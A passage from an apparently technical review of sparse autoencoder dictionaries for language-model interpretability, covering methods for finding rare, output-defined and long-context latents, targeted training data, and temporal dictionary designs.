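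Average sensitivity scores fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for firing rate. Lower sensitivity is therefore a drawback of using larger dictionaries to capture rarer concepts.

One known cause is absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs where both apply. Suppose a dictionary has latents for mathematics and for algebra. The sparsity penalty favours using one latent where two would otherwise fire, so training may cause the mathematics latent not to fire on algebra. Its top examples would still all be about mathematics, and they wouldn't show that algebra is missing.

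The study provides little evidence about rare or long-range latents. To be included, a latent needed at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens, or about one in every 133,000. Tian and colleagues also dropped latents that often stopped firing when the examples were shortened, which removed those that depend on earlier text. Together, these rules excluded 79 percent of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries. The scores for the rest may therefore be too optimistic a guide to rare and long-range latents.

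### Descriptions from a latent's effects

A latent's decoder direction is available even if no sampled text activates it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, used this in two methods. The first, VocabProj, takes the decoder direction *v* and calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary:

w = W × LayerNorm(v)

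Here LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the unembedding matrix, which converts the model's final activation into scores for the next token. A language model then writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second method, TokenChange, sets the latent to a high value while the model reads 32 short prompts, then lists the tokens whose scores change most.

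Both methods use 100 to 1,000 times less compute than even a small search for top-activating examples. On average, their descriptions better predicted how a latent changes the model's output, while descriptions from top examples better predicted which inputs activate it. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results on both tests.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used the output-based descriptions to search for inputs that would activate latents that looked dead. They took 1,850 latents that had never fired in Neuronpedia's sample for Gemma 2 2B. For each, they had a language model write 150 sentences that fitted the descriptions, and made another 1,450 prompts by combining the listed tokens at random. Of the latents trained on the residual stream, 62 percent fired on at least one prompt, compared with 9 percent of those trained on the output of the MLP layers. One latent whose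 output tokens suggested video games fired on a prompt about player choices and branching stories.

These results show that many latents with no examples on a dashboard can still fire. They are weaker evidence that the latents detect rare concepts. Of the latents that fired, 73 percent did so on a prompt with only one token after the start-of-text marker. Activations change quickly over the first few tokens, so some of these latents may have responded to unusual activations near the start. With 1,600 prompts per latent, others may have fired by chance.

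A latent's effects can also be a poor clue to its trigger. *From Input to Output*, the September 2026 study that introduced an agent called DAFI, examined 215 latents with reliable descriptions of both their triggers and their effects. In 71 percent, the two did not express the same concept. They were usually still related, as with a latent that fires on tourism and promotes place names such as Malibu. But another latent fires on the word "progress" and promotes British English words such as "whilst", from which nobody could have guessed the trigger.

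For a rare trigger, the output side is most useful as a source of guesses. Researchers could use it to find that a latent makes an unusual command more likely, even if no text in the sample activates the latent, but they would still have to work out when it fires. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the method may not work for features that are hard to express in words, such as those for a token's position.

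### Reading the weights

In *Beyond Activation Patterns*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the model's unembedding matrix, as in VocabProj. They also multiplied its encoder direction by the embedding matrix, which holds the initial vector for each token, to list the tokens whose embeddings best match the latent. Neither calculation requires running any text through the model.

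They counted a latent as having a clear meaning if its top ten tokens were spelled alike, those tokens had similar embeddings, and a few tokens had much higher scores than the rest. About a quarter of the latents in the Gemma 2 dictionaries passed all three tests. The exact share depends on the cutoffs, which they set at the median scores of a single layer.

Reading the input side works mainly in early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early latents matched a clear set of input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the model. By then, attention has mixed in information from other tokens, so an activation no longer resembles the embedding of a single word. This method could therefore reveal that an early latent detects a rare word absent from the corpus, but it is much less likely to reveal that a latent responds to a situation.

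Liu and Deng also studied how latents direct attention in the next layer. An attention head compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and gives the best matches the most attention. They multiplied decoder directions by the query and key weights to estimate which latents would make a token attend to which others. They tested these estimates by removing latents with a strong predicted effect, which changed attention far more than removing similar latents without one.

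The calculation shows what the latent makes the next layer look for. It leaves out the earlier layers, through which the latent gets the information it depends on. This limits its use for long-range features, even though attention is how a model retrieves information from much earlier text.

### Scanning the vocabulary

DAFI's agent searches for triggers directly. It puts each token of the vocabulary into a short template and records whether the latent fires. For Gemma 2 2B, the first scan uses 255,994 two-token prompts, each with an opening marker followed by one candidate. The agent proposes a label from the results and tests it on sentences that should activate the latent and similar ones that should not. If the label fails, the agent can revise it or change the template.

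The first scan covers nearly every token, including those missing from the dashboard. For one latent, "the" dominated the 45 examples on Neuronpedia. In the scan, the latent also fired on "inthe" and on Italian words for "in the", such as "nella" and "nei". None of the 22 tokens that activated it there appeared in the 45 examples.

Another latent did not fire on any token in the first scan. The agent then put "Despite" in front of the candidate tokens. It tried a random sample first and, after a few of them made the latent fire, scanned the whole vocabulary again.

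| Text before the candidate | Candidates tried | Candidates that activated the latent | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker only | 255,994 | 0 | 0 |
| Opening marker and "Despite" | 50,000, chosen at random | 4 | 7.75 |
| Opening marker and "Despite" | 255,994 | 39 | 9.75 |

The tokens that activated the latent included "soundness", "flawless", "manageable" and "reassurance". The latent seems to respond to a favourable quality after a word that signals a contrast. The first scan included all these tokens, so the added word made the difference, and the latent would have looked dead without the second template.

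Scanning does not replace a corpus. On 100 latents, labels that began from a scan scored 88.5 percent after revision, compared with 91.4 percent for those that began from Neuronpedia's examples. Scanning also saves tokens only when few latents are examined. Scanning for one latent took 87 percent fewer tokens on average than the dashboard's corpus, but scanning for all 100 took 86 percent more, because some latents needed further scans.

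The "Despite" case also shows how quickly the search grows. Testing every possible pair of first and second words would require about 66 billion prompts, and each additional word that can vary multiplies that number by roughly 256,000. The agent can therefore test only the contexts it thinks of, and it could easily miss a trigger of several unrelated words.

A distant-evidence feature, such as one for a command that contradicts a much earlier instruction, is harder still, because no template of a few tokens contains the instruction. A longer template need not take much more computation, because the model can process the shared opening once and reuse the result for every candidate. But the agent would need to include the right instruction in that opening, and if the latent hasn't fired, there are no activating examples to suggest which instruction to use. Output-based descriptions might help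 if the latent promotes recognisable words, such as those of a refusal. Researchers could then write long documents that might lead to a refusal and check whether the latent fires.

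## Adding rare material to the training data on purpose

Researchers can help a dictionary learn rare concepts by making them more common in its training text, instead of enlarging the dictionary. Suppose a topic accounts for one token in 100,000 of a corpus, and a concept occurs once per 1,000 tokens of text on that topic. The concept then occurs once in 100 million tokens of the corpus, far too rarely for a dictionary with 12 million live latents. If researchers add enough text on the topic to fill 1 percent of the training mix, the concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens, well above the threshold.

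### A topic missing from 34 million latents

Anthropic tried adding rare material in September 2024. Its researchers were looking for latents specific to biological weapons, but found few in the dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. The most relevant ones concerned dangerous or illegal items in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After they added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix, they found latents specific to the subject.

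The result bears on whether a concept needs to be common in the dictionary's training text or in the model's, which the London boroughs test left open. Anthropic changed only the dictionary's text, so the model must already have represented these concepts distinctly enough for the dictionary to learn them, and the dictionary had lacked examples.

This evidence is thin, however. The experiment covered one topic, and Anthropic did not report how much synthetic text it added, how many specific latents resulted or whether other topics lost any. Anthropic presented the work as the kind of preliminary result a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

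*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a follow-up by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, used latents to sort harmful prompts from harmless ones. Adding synthetic text to the training data improved the results on all the synthetic test sets but not on the one written by people, so some of the improvement may have come from latents that respond to the style of synthetic text.

Researchers also need to include the extra text when they label the latents, because the new ones may never fire on a sample of ordinary web pages.

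### Refusal in web text and in chat

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test of how training text affects a dictionary. They trained two dictionaries, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot. The settings were identical, but one dictionary was trained on 400 million tokens from the Pile and the other on 400 million tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

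The test concept was the refusal direction, which is the model's average activation at the end of harmful requests minus its average activation at the end of harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model much less likely to refuse.

Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild the direction from a few latents of each dictionary. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to do better than a single latent from the chat dictionary. The chat dictionary's two most important latents fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile dictionary's two most important latents fired mostly at the end of the chatbot's answers and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile dictionary had a latent for harmful subjects, but it tended to fire on words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared.

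The usual quality measures barely showed this difference. On chat text, the Pile dictionary explained 75 percent of the variance, compared with 81 percent for the chat dictionary.

Kissane and colleagues trained only one dictionary for each combination of model and text, so chance could have affected the results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two runs of a dictionary with 131,000 latents shared only 30 percent of them. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because two other dictionaries also represented refusal better than the Pile dictionary did. One was trained on chat text and the base model, the version of Qwen without chat training. The other was trained on the users' instructions alone, which came to only 100 million tokens. For refusal, the choice of text therefore mattered more than whether the activations came from the chatbot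 or its base model.

### Starting from a small seed set

Many rare topics have no large existing collection of text like LMSYS-Chat-1M. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start from a small seed set of examples, search a large corpus for similar text, and fine-tune a general dictionary on what they find. They call the result a specialised sparse autoencoder.

In their main experiment, the seed set was about 9,200 tokens of physics papers. From it they retrieved 13.9 million tokens of OpenWebText, then used these to fine-tune a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B. They compared three ways of choosing the text:

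- BM25 is a standard keyword search. It favours documents that share words with the seed set, especially unusual words.
- Dense retrieval uses a separate language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then picks the documents whose lists are most similar to those of the seed set.
- TracIn estimates how much training on a document would help the dictionary reconstruct the seed set. It is expensive, so Muhamed and colleagues first used one of the other methods to narrow the corpus to 1 percent.

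The TracIn score for a candidate document *z* and the seed set *s* is the dot product of two gradients:

score(z, s) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(s)

Here L is the dictionary's loss. A high score means the training step that reduces the loss on *z* would also reduce it on *s*.

Muhamed and colleagues compared the methods by measuring how well the model predicted physics text when it used each dictionary's reconstructions. The two versions with TracIn did best, followed closely by dense retrieval alone and then BM25. Fine-tuning on all of OpenWebText did worst. BM25 and repeated training on the seed set did much worse when the test text was physics instructions instead of papers, probably because both methods taught the dictionary too much about the wording and layout of physics papers. An experiment on toxic text gave a similar ranking.

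Dense retrieval seems a sensible default, since TracIn added little. But a search can return only what the corpus contains, so if the corpus has almost nothing on a topic, researchers have to write new text, as Anthropic did.

Muhamed and colleagues also checked whether the specialised dictionary covered rarer physics vocabulary. For each latent, they listed the ten output tokens it promotes most, then counted how many tokens from physics papers appeared on at least one list. The dictionary fine-tuned on retrieved text covered a considerably larger share of the rare tokens than the one fine-tuned on all of OpenWebText, and many of the extra tokens were physics terms. This is only indirect evidence that the latents detect those terms, because the tokens a latent promotes often differ from the text that activates it.

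### A loss that favours the worst reconstructions

Even within physics text, some concepts are much rarer than others, and ordinary training still favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss. For a batch of *N* inputs with losses L₁ to L_N, it is

tilted loss = (1/t) × log[(e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N]

The tilt *t* controls how much the largest losses dominate. The formula approaches the ordinary average as *t* approaches zero, and the largest loss in the batch as *t* grows. During training, each input's gradient has a weight proportional to e^(tL), where L is that input's loss, so badly reconstructed inputs have more influence. The table shows these weights for a batch of three inputs with losses of 1, 2 and 4.

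| Tilt | Weight of the input with loss 1 | Weight of the input with loss 2 | Weight of the input with loss 4 | Tilted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.33 |
| 1 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% | 3.07 |
| 5 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | above 99.9% | 3.78 |

A feature without a latent leaves an unusually large error on the few inputs where it appears, so the tilt gives those inputs more weight. Muhamed and colleagues used tilts as high as one billion, at which almost only the input with the largest error in each batch affects training. In a test on a tiny model trained on children's stories, tilting reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error.

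On physics text, adding the tilt to dense retrieval shifted coverage further towards rare tokens. Muhamed and colleagues scaled each dictionary's curve to end at the same total, so this shift doesn't necessarily mean that more tokens were covered.

Tilted training also produced broader latents, which fired on more inputs. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as trading precision for recall. A broad latent is more likely to fire when a rare concept appears, but it also fires on other things. The higher recall is useful for flagging text for closer inspection. Ordinary training gives narrower latents, which are better for changing one specific behaviour. Labels predicted the activations of tilted latents better than those of ordinary ones, perhaps because broad latents are easier to describe.

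The tilt cannot help with a concept that is missing from the batch. It also gives weight to every large error, including the nonlinear error that extra latents hardly reduce, so a strong tilt could focus much of the training on inputs that are simply hard to reconstruct. Muhamed and colleagues warn that high tilts can make training slow and numerically unstable.

### A practical test on biographies

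To see whether specialised dictionaries are more useful in practice, Muhamed and colleagues tried to remove gender bias from a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then switched off the latents that contributed most to its use of gender, and tested it on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They trained the specialised dictionary without the tilt, on 8 million tokens retrieved using only five biographies as the seed set.

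The measure that best reveals the bias is accuracy on the worst of the four groups, such as male nurses.

| Dictionary | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy after retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth of its latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

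The specialised dictionary raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but retraining the classifier after switching off the latents reduced the advantage to half a point. It stayed large only for the smaller dictionaries. Specialising therefore helped most when the general dictionary lacked relevant latents, as it would for a rare concept. But gender and these two professions are common subjects, so the experiment did not test rare concepts directly.

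### Specialising without forgetting

Fine-tuning a whole dictionary on one topic can damage its latents for other topics. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) took a dictionary trained on general web text and fine-tuned it on United Nations debates. The share of variance it explained rose from about 0.69 to 0.85 on the debates but fell from 0.72 to 0.52 on general text.

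Their alternative, SAE Boost, leaves the general dictionary unchanged and trains a second one to reconstruct the first one's error on text about the new topic. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. A second dictionary with only 1,024 latents raised the variance explained on the debates to 0.77 without affecting the reconstruction of general text. The largest improvement was on Russian text, from 0.46 to 0.73. The separate dictionaries added for chemistry, Russian and the debates worked almost as well together as they did individually.

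Most of SAE Boost's benefit probably came from leaving the old latents unchanged rather than from training on the error. Koriagin and colleagues also tried adding 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the general dictionary and training only those. This matched SAE Boost on the debates and did almost as well on general text, though it used slightly more active latents.

### Dictionaries for chat and reasoning

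Researchers have since trained more dictionaries on the kinds of text that chatbots produce. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Block* that how researchers divide conversations also matters. The usual method joins documents together and cuts the result into blocks of equal length, so the model may read part of an unrelated conversation before the one being studied. When Li and colleagues processed each conversation separately, 21.1 percent of the latents for a small Llama chatbot met their standard for high quality. With blocks, the figure was 10.2 percent for training on the same conversations and 7.0 percent for training on the Pile.

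Web text remains common as training data. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses dictionaries trained on OpenWebText to study three chatbots. A large enough general dictionary may still capture chat behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI used pretraining documents to train a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's base model, then used the dictionary to study chatbots built on that model.

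Other projects train on the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. For *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), researchers averaged the activations within each of 430,122 sentences of such reasoning. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) describes dictionaries trained on a public collection of about 114,000 reasoning examples from the model DeepSeek-R1. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), researchers trained one dictionary on 108 million tokens that included reasoning and another on 65 million tokens without it.

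Adding more reasoning text to the training data does not guarantee latents for reasoning itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that a latent that fires on reasoning may only be responding to typical words. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* used stretches of only 1,024 tokens, so it would still miss features that depend on something earlier in a long chain of reasoning. None of these projects focuses on the long transcripts of AI agents that use tools, where such features may matter most.

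Adding relevant text does not always help. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well latents could detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. Fine-tuning the Gemma Scope dictionaries on conversations closed only about half the gap to a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning text made no significant difference. The researchers caution that their measurements were noisy, and harmful intent may be a mixture of concepts that the model does not represent as one feature.

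### Whether researchers must know what to look for

The linear probe in that test was almost perfect, even on types of jailbreak absent from its training data. This raises an objection to the whole approach. To add text about a concept, researchers must already know that the concept matters and have some examples of it. With labelled examples, they could train a probe instead of a dictionary.

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept much of this objection. They argue that dictionaries are most useful for discovering concepts that researchers could not have specified in advance, and that simpler methods are often better for known concepts. One reason is that a reconstruction cannot contain more information about a concept than the original activation, and usually contains less.

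For known concepts, the evidence mostly favours simpler methods over dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested dictionaries on 113 classification tasks and found no way of combining them with simpler methods that consistently beat the simpler methods alone. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that probes also did better than dictionary latents at recognising whether a question is answerable when the training and test questions came from the same domain. The latents varied in how well they carried over to other domains.

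Researchers can choose a broad topic without knowing which features the model has within it. Peng and colleagues define an unknown concept as one that the researcher could not have named as the answer to their question, even if it is familiar once someone points it out. A dictionary trained on the topic gives a list of latents, some of which may be unexpected, whereas a probe for the whole topic gives only a score for each text.

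O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. They did not choose the medical concepts in advance, and found latents for infectious mononucleosis, the sense of taste and hair cells in the ear. Their dictionaries explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size. They also left less error that could be predicted linearly from the activations, which suggests that they missed fewer medical features.

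Rare concepts stay rare in the training data if the chosen topic is too broad, but if it is too narrow, the dictionary may use its spare latents to split the same few concepts into ever finer variants. A narrow topic also usually offers less text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well after relatively little training data, but needs more before separate runs learn the same latents. A dictionary trained on a small specialist collection may therefore reconstruct activations on that topic well but learn a different set of latents each time it is trained.

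Adding text on even a well-chosen topic helps only with features that activate on that text. If a model has a rare feature that activates during routine bookkeeping, added text about weapons or deception may never activate it.

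## Dictionaries that take the order of tokens into account

A standard SAE ignores token order, even when it is trained on better text. Researchers usually shuffle the activations before training, and the loss does not depend on their order, so the SAE gets no information about which activations came from the same passage or which came first. Since late 2025, three groups of researchers have designed dictionaries that do use token order. These dictionaries are good at finding properties that last over many tokens, such as topic. Distant-evidence features are harder for them to find, because such a feature may appear at a single late token.

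### The independence assumption

The standard loss contains an assumption about language that is easy to overlook, as Lubana, Rager and colleagues showed in *Priors in Time* (2025). Over a text of T tokens, the loss is a sum with one error term and one penalty per token:

(‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + λR(z₁)) + … + (‖x_T − x̂_T‖² + λR(z_T))

Here R(z) measures how active the latents are, for example by adding up their values. Minimising this sum is equivalent to finding the most probable latents in a statistical model. The error terms correspond to the probability of the activations given the latents, and the penalties correspond to a prior, which is how probable each pattern of latents was before anyone saw the activations. Adding penalties is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the prior is

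P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ e^(−λR(z₁)) × … × e^(−λR(z_T))

The prior is a product of one factor per token, so it treats the latents at different tokens as independent. The factors all have the same form, so under the prior the number of active latents has the same distribution at token 10 as at token 10,000. A TopK encoder has no penalty, but its fixed limit on active latents has the same effect.

The assumption affects which solutions training favors. If a topic feature is active at strength 1 on 100 tokens in a row, the penalty is the same as for 100 unrelated features that are each active once at that strength. In a TopK dictionary, the topic's latent takes one of the *k* places at each of those tokens. A prior that allowed for continuity would penalize the lasting feature less. A standard SAE can still learn a latent that fires throughout a passage if that reduces the error enough, because the language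 model has already put contextual information into each activation.

Lubana and colleagues checked the assumption against activations from two language models reading text from the Pile. As a control, they built an artificial signal whose statistics do not change with position. They estimated the intrinsic dimension at each position, which is roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary. It rose steadily through the text for the real activations and stayed nearly constant for the control. The correlation between an activation and earlier ones also depended on position in the real activations but not in the control.

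They then tried to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of the ones before it. With 500 earlier tokens, this captured up to 80 percent of the variance. By chance, 500 random directions would capture about 22 percent in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations. The gap is wide enough to leave little doubt that activations are correlated over time.

The evidence that later tokens contain more features is less direct. The dimension estimate compares many texts at the same position, so it may rise partly because texts differ more at later positions. If later tokens do contain more features, a fixed number of active latents becomes too small, which could be one reason Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error in the residual stream kept rising with position.

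Lubana and colleagues also prove a consequence of setting the limit too low. Suppose the activations near some point can vary in *m* independent ways, and the SAE may use only *K* latents, with *K* no larger than *m*. If the SAE still reconstructs those activations well, some activations very close to each other must have different sets of active latents. This means the dictionary splits a continuous range of meanings into patches, each with its own latents. Patches like these use up latents that could otherwise represent the London boroughs and San Francisco neighbourhoods.

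### Predictable and new parts of an activation

The alternative that Lubana and colleagues propose, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens can account for and a part that is new:

x_t ≈ Dp_t + Dn_t

Both parts use the same dictionary of directions D. An attention step, similar to the one inside a language model, computes p_t. It compares the current activation with all earlier ones and forms a weighted mixture of those that match best. An ordinary SAE encoder then computes n_t from what is left, x_t − Dp_t. Training minimises

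‖x_t − D(p_t + n_t)‖² + λR(n_t)

The sparsity penalty applies only to the new part, so it no longer penalizes a topic that continues from the previous sentence. The method still assumes independence for the new part, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge is debatable. Calling the other part "predictable" is slightly generous, because the method uses the current activation to select which earlier tokens to draw on.

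Lubana and colleagues trained the method and several standard SAEs on 1 billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. On web text, the method explained 79 percent of the variance, the same as the best standard SAE. They also divided the activations of a story into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half, and scored how closely the structure of each half matched that of the method's two parts and the standard SAEs, where 1 means the same structure. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, and the new part's scores were almost exactly the reverse. Standard SAEs scored 0.54 with the fast half and at most 0.37 with the slow half.

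Several further tests looked at structure that exists only in the context:

- In 50 synthetic stories with clear event boundaries, the predictable part was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. Standard SAEs showed little similarity in either case.
- In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb, the predictable part grouped the words according to the correct reading. Standard SAEs grouped them according to the misleading one.
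- In the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chatbot conversations, only the predictable part cleanly separated the user's words from the chatbot's.

The most demanding test used random walks on a small graph. Lubana and colleagues assigned a familiar word to each point, moved at random between neighbouring points, and gave the model the resulting list of 500 words. The model could learn the graph only from this list, and by the end its predictions followed the graph's connections. The layout of the graph was clearly visible in the predictable part but only partly visible in the standard SAEs. When the researchers replaced the final token's representation with that of another point, the model's predictions changed as the graph implied for four of the nine points. None of the other dictionaries allowed such an edit. This is the best evidence from any of the three designs that a dictionary can capture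 information the model inferred from hundreds of tokens of context.

However, the predictable part is not sparse, so it does not give a short list of latents to label. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports about 3,700 non-zero entries per token, out of 16,384, for Gemma 2 2B. The method explained 29 percent of the variance with only the 20 entries that contributed most, compared with 72 percent for a standard SAE. The attention step also added about a billion trainable parameters. This comparison comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, and it used half as many training tokens as Lubana and colleagues did. But the density follows from the design, which does not limit the number of non-zero entries in the predictable part.

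Training can also fail. In Llama, the new part often took over late in training and the predictable part contributed nothing, until Lubana and colleagues changed the sparsity rule. In a layer about four fifths of the way through Llama, the predictable part never dominated. They suggest that late layers may discard context that the next word does not need, so a standard SAE could be the right tool there.

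### Latents that agree with their neighbours

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the sparse latents and change the loss. They observe that many SAE latents respond to trivial details, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence. Meaning usually changes slowly over a text, while grammar changes from word to word, so they reserve a block of 20 percent of the roughly 16,000 latents for slowly changing properties and leave the rest free to change at every token.

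The loss has three terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂_slow‖² + ‖x − x̂_all‖² + αC

The first makes the reserved block reconstruct the activation as well as it can alone. The second lets the free block fill in what is missing. The third, C, is a contrastive loss that pushes the reserved latents to agree between neighbouring tokens. Training uses batches of N pairs, each consisting of a token and the one before it. Let s(i, j) be the cosine similarity between the reserved latents at the current token of pair *i* and those at the earlier token of pair *j*. The contribution of pair *i* is

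−log [ e^(s(i, i)) / (e^(s(i, 1)) + … + e^(s(i, N))) ]

and C averages this over the batch, then adds the same quantity with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. Latents are never negative, so every similarity lies between 0 and 1. For a large batch with mostly small similarities, the contribution is therefore close to

log N + (average similarity to all pairs) − (similarity within the pair)

The last term rewards agreement between neighbours. The middle term prevents this agreement from arising simply because the reserved latents have the same values on every text.

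Bhalla and colleagues trained these dictionaries on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction was only slightly worse than with a standard SAE. For Gemma, the dictionary explained 75 percent of the variance, compared with 76 percent for the standard SAE. Labels scored 0.83 for both. The reserved latents also changed less from token to token than the corresponding block of a Matryoshka SAE, scoring 0.10 compared with 0.15 on a measure where lower is smoother.

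To see what information the latents carry, Bhalla and colleagues took the last 20 tokens of exam questions and trained simple classifiers on a few latents at a time. The classifiers predicted a token's subject area, the question it came from, or its part of speech. The new dictionaries did clearly better than standard ones on the first two tasks and about as well on the third. The table shows how changes to the design affected accuracy, in percentage points, for classifiers using five latents from Pythia.

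| Change to the design | Subject area | Source question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair each token with a random earlier one, fewer than 25 tokens back | −2 | +11 | −10 |
| Reserve half of the latents | +2 | +9 | −8 |
| Reserve a tenth of the latents | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Replace the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on differences | −7 | −10 | +1 |

The first row is the most relevant to long context. Bhalla and colleagues describe this variant as pairing a token with any earlier one, but in practice the two were always fewer than 25 tokens apart. Even this modest distance made the latents much better at identifying which text a token came from, and worse at capturing grammar. It is an open question whether the trend would continue for pairs thousands of tokens apart. The subject often changes over such distances, which weakens the assumption that two tokens from one text should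 look alike.

When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated passages, some latents kept firing after the passage they belonged to had ended, which suggests that the latents pick up information left over from earlier text. The encoder processes only one activation at a time and has no memory, so the later activations must still have contained something that these latents responded to.

The dictionaries also proved useful for exploring data. Bhalla and colleagues compared pairs of chatbot replies that people had rated for harmlessness. As expected, latents for crime and violence were more active on the rejected replies, but so were latents for transition words and legal language. This led the researchers to notice that the rejected replies were longer, averaging 49 tokens against 38. A standard SAE had produced mostly irrelevant latents, such as one for bicycle components. Dictionaries are supposed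 to help find unexpected patterns like this one, but replies this short do not test long context.

### A timescale for each latent

Both designs reserve part of the dictionary in advance for slowly changing information. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, from July 2026, instead presents a method that learns from reconstruction how long each latent should last.

The study first asked whether a feature's direction remains in the activations after its latent has fired. It used standard SAEs for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, on documents of up to 1,024 tokens. Let the signal be the strength of the activation along the latent's decoder direction. The persistence after τ tokens is

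R(τ) = (average signal τ tokens after firing − overall average) / (average signal at firing − overall average)

A persistence of 1 means the signal is still at full strength, and 0 means it has returned to normal. For a standard SAE on Pythia, the median latent had a persistence of 0.62 after one token, 0.16 after 64 and 0.10 after 512. For Gemma, it was still 0.04 after 512 tokens. In a control made of sentences from different documents, persistence fell to about zero.

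This shows that the signal lasts, but not why. A document that mentions a subject once is likely to mention it again, as Church's counts of "Noriega" showed. The average signal 512 tokens after a firing may therefore be high because the subject has come up again, rather than because the model kept a trace of the first mention. The control disrupts both, so it cannot show which one is responsible. The analysis also left out latents that fired fewer than 256 times, so it does not cover rare ones.

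A second test measured whether earlier latents help to reconstruct a later activation. The researchers kept the SAE fixed and added a correction along each latent's direction, using the latent's value τ tokens earlier and one learned weight per latent. The benefit was very small. On Pythia, the correction removed 0.89 percent of the error when τ was 1 and 0.22 percent when it was 32. On Gemma, it removed about 0.40 percent at τ = 1 and 0.02 percent at τ = 16. Latents from unrelated text did not help.

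The new design gives each latent a state *h* that carries over from token to token:

h_t = λh_(t−1) + (1 − λ)a_t

Here a_t is the latent's new activation at token *t*, which a standard sparse encoder computes, and λ is a persistence coefficient between 0 and 0.999 (unrelated to the λ that scales the sparsity penalty). The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from the states. If λ is 0, the latent works as in a standard SAE. If λ is close to 1, the state changes slowly, and the contribution of a single firing is multiplied by λ at each later token. Training adjusts λ together with the other weights, so a latent acquires a long timescale only if carrying its state forward reduces the reconstruction error.

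Most of the learned timescales were very short, as the following conversion of coefficients into half-lives shows.

| Latent | λ | Tokens until half the signal is gone | Signal left after 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, Pythia 160M | 0.125 | 0.3 | below 0.001% |
| 95th percentile, Pythia 12B | 0.622 | 1.5 | below 0.001% |
| Slowest published example, Pythia 160M (ethnic diversity and discrimination) | 0.703 | 2.0 | below 0.001% |
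| Slowest published example, Gemma 2 2B (cosmology) | 0.918 | 8.1 | 1.4% |
| Highest value the design allows | 0.999 | 693 | 95% |

Short training stretches are probably not the main reason. Lengthening them from 32 to 512 tokens on Pythia 160M raised the median coefficient by only about 0.03 and the 95th percentile by about 0.11. Model size made more difference, with the median rising from 0.125 in the smallest of seven Pythia models to 0.338 in the largest.

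A more likely explanation is that the SAE barely needs a memory because the language model already has one. If the model represents the current topic in every activation, the encoder can detect it afresh at each token, and carrying the old value forward adds almost nothing. The tiny gains in the correction test also support this explanation. A learned timescale of eight tokens therefore does not mean that the model stops representing the topic after eight tokens.

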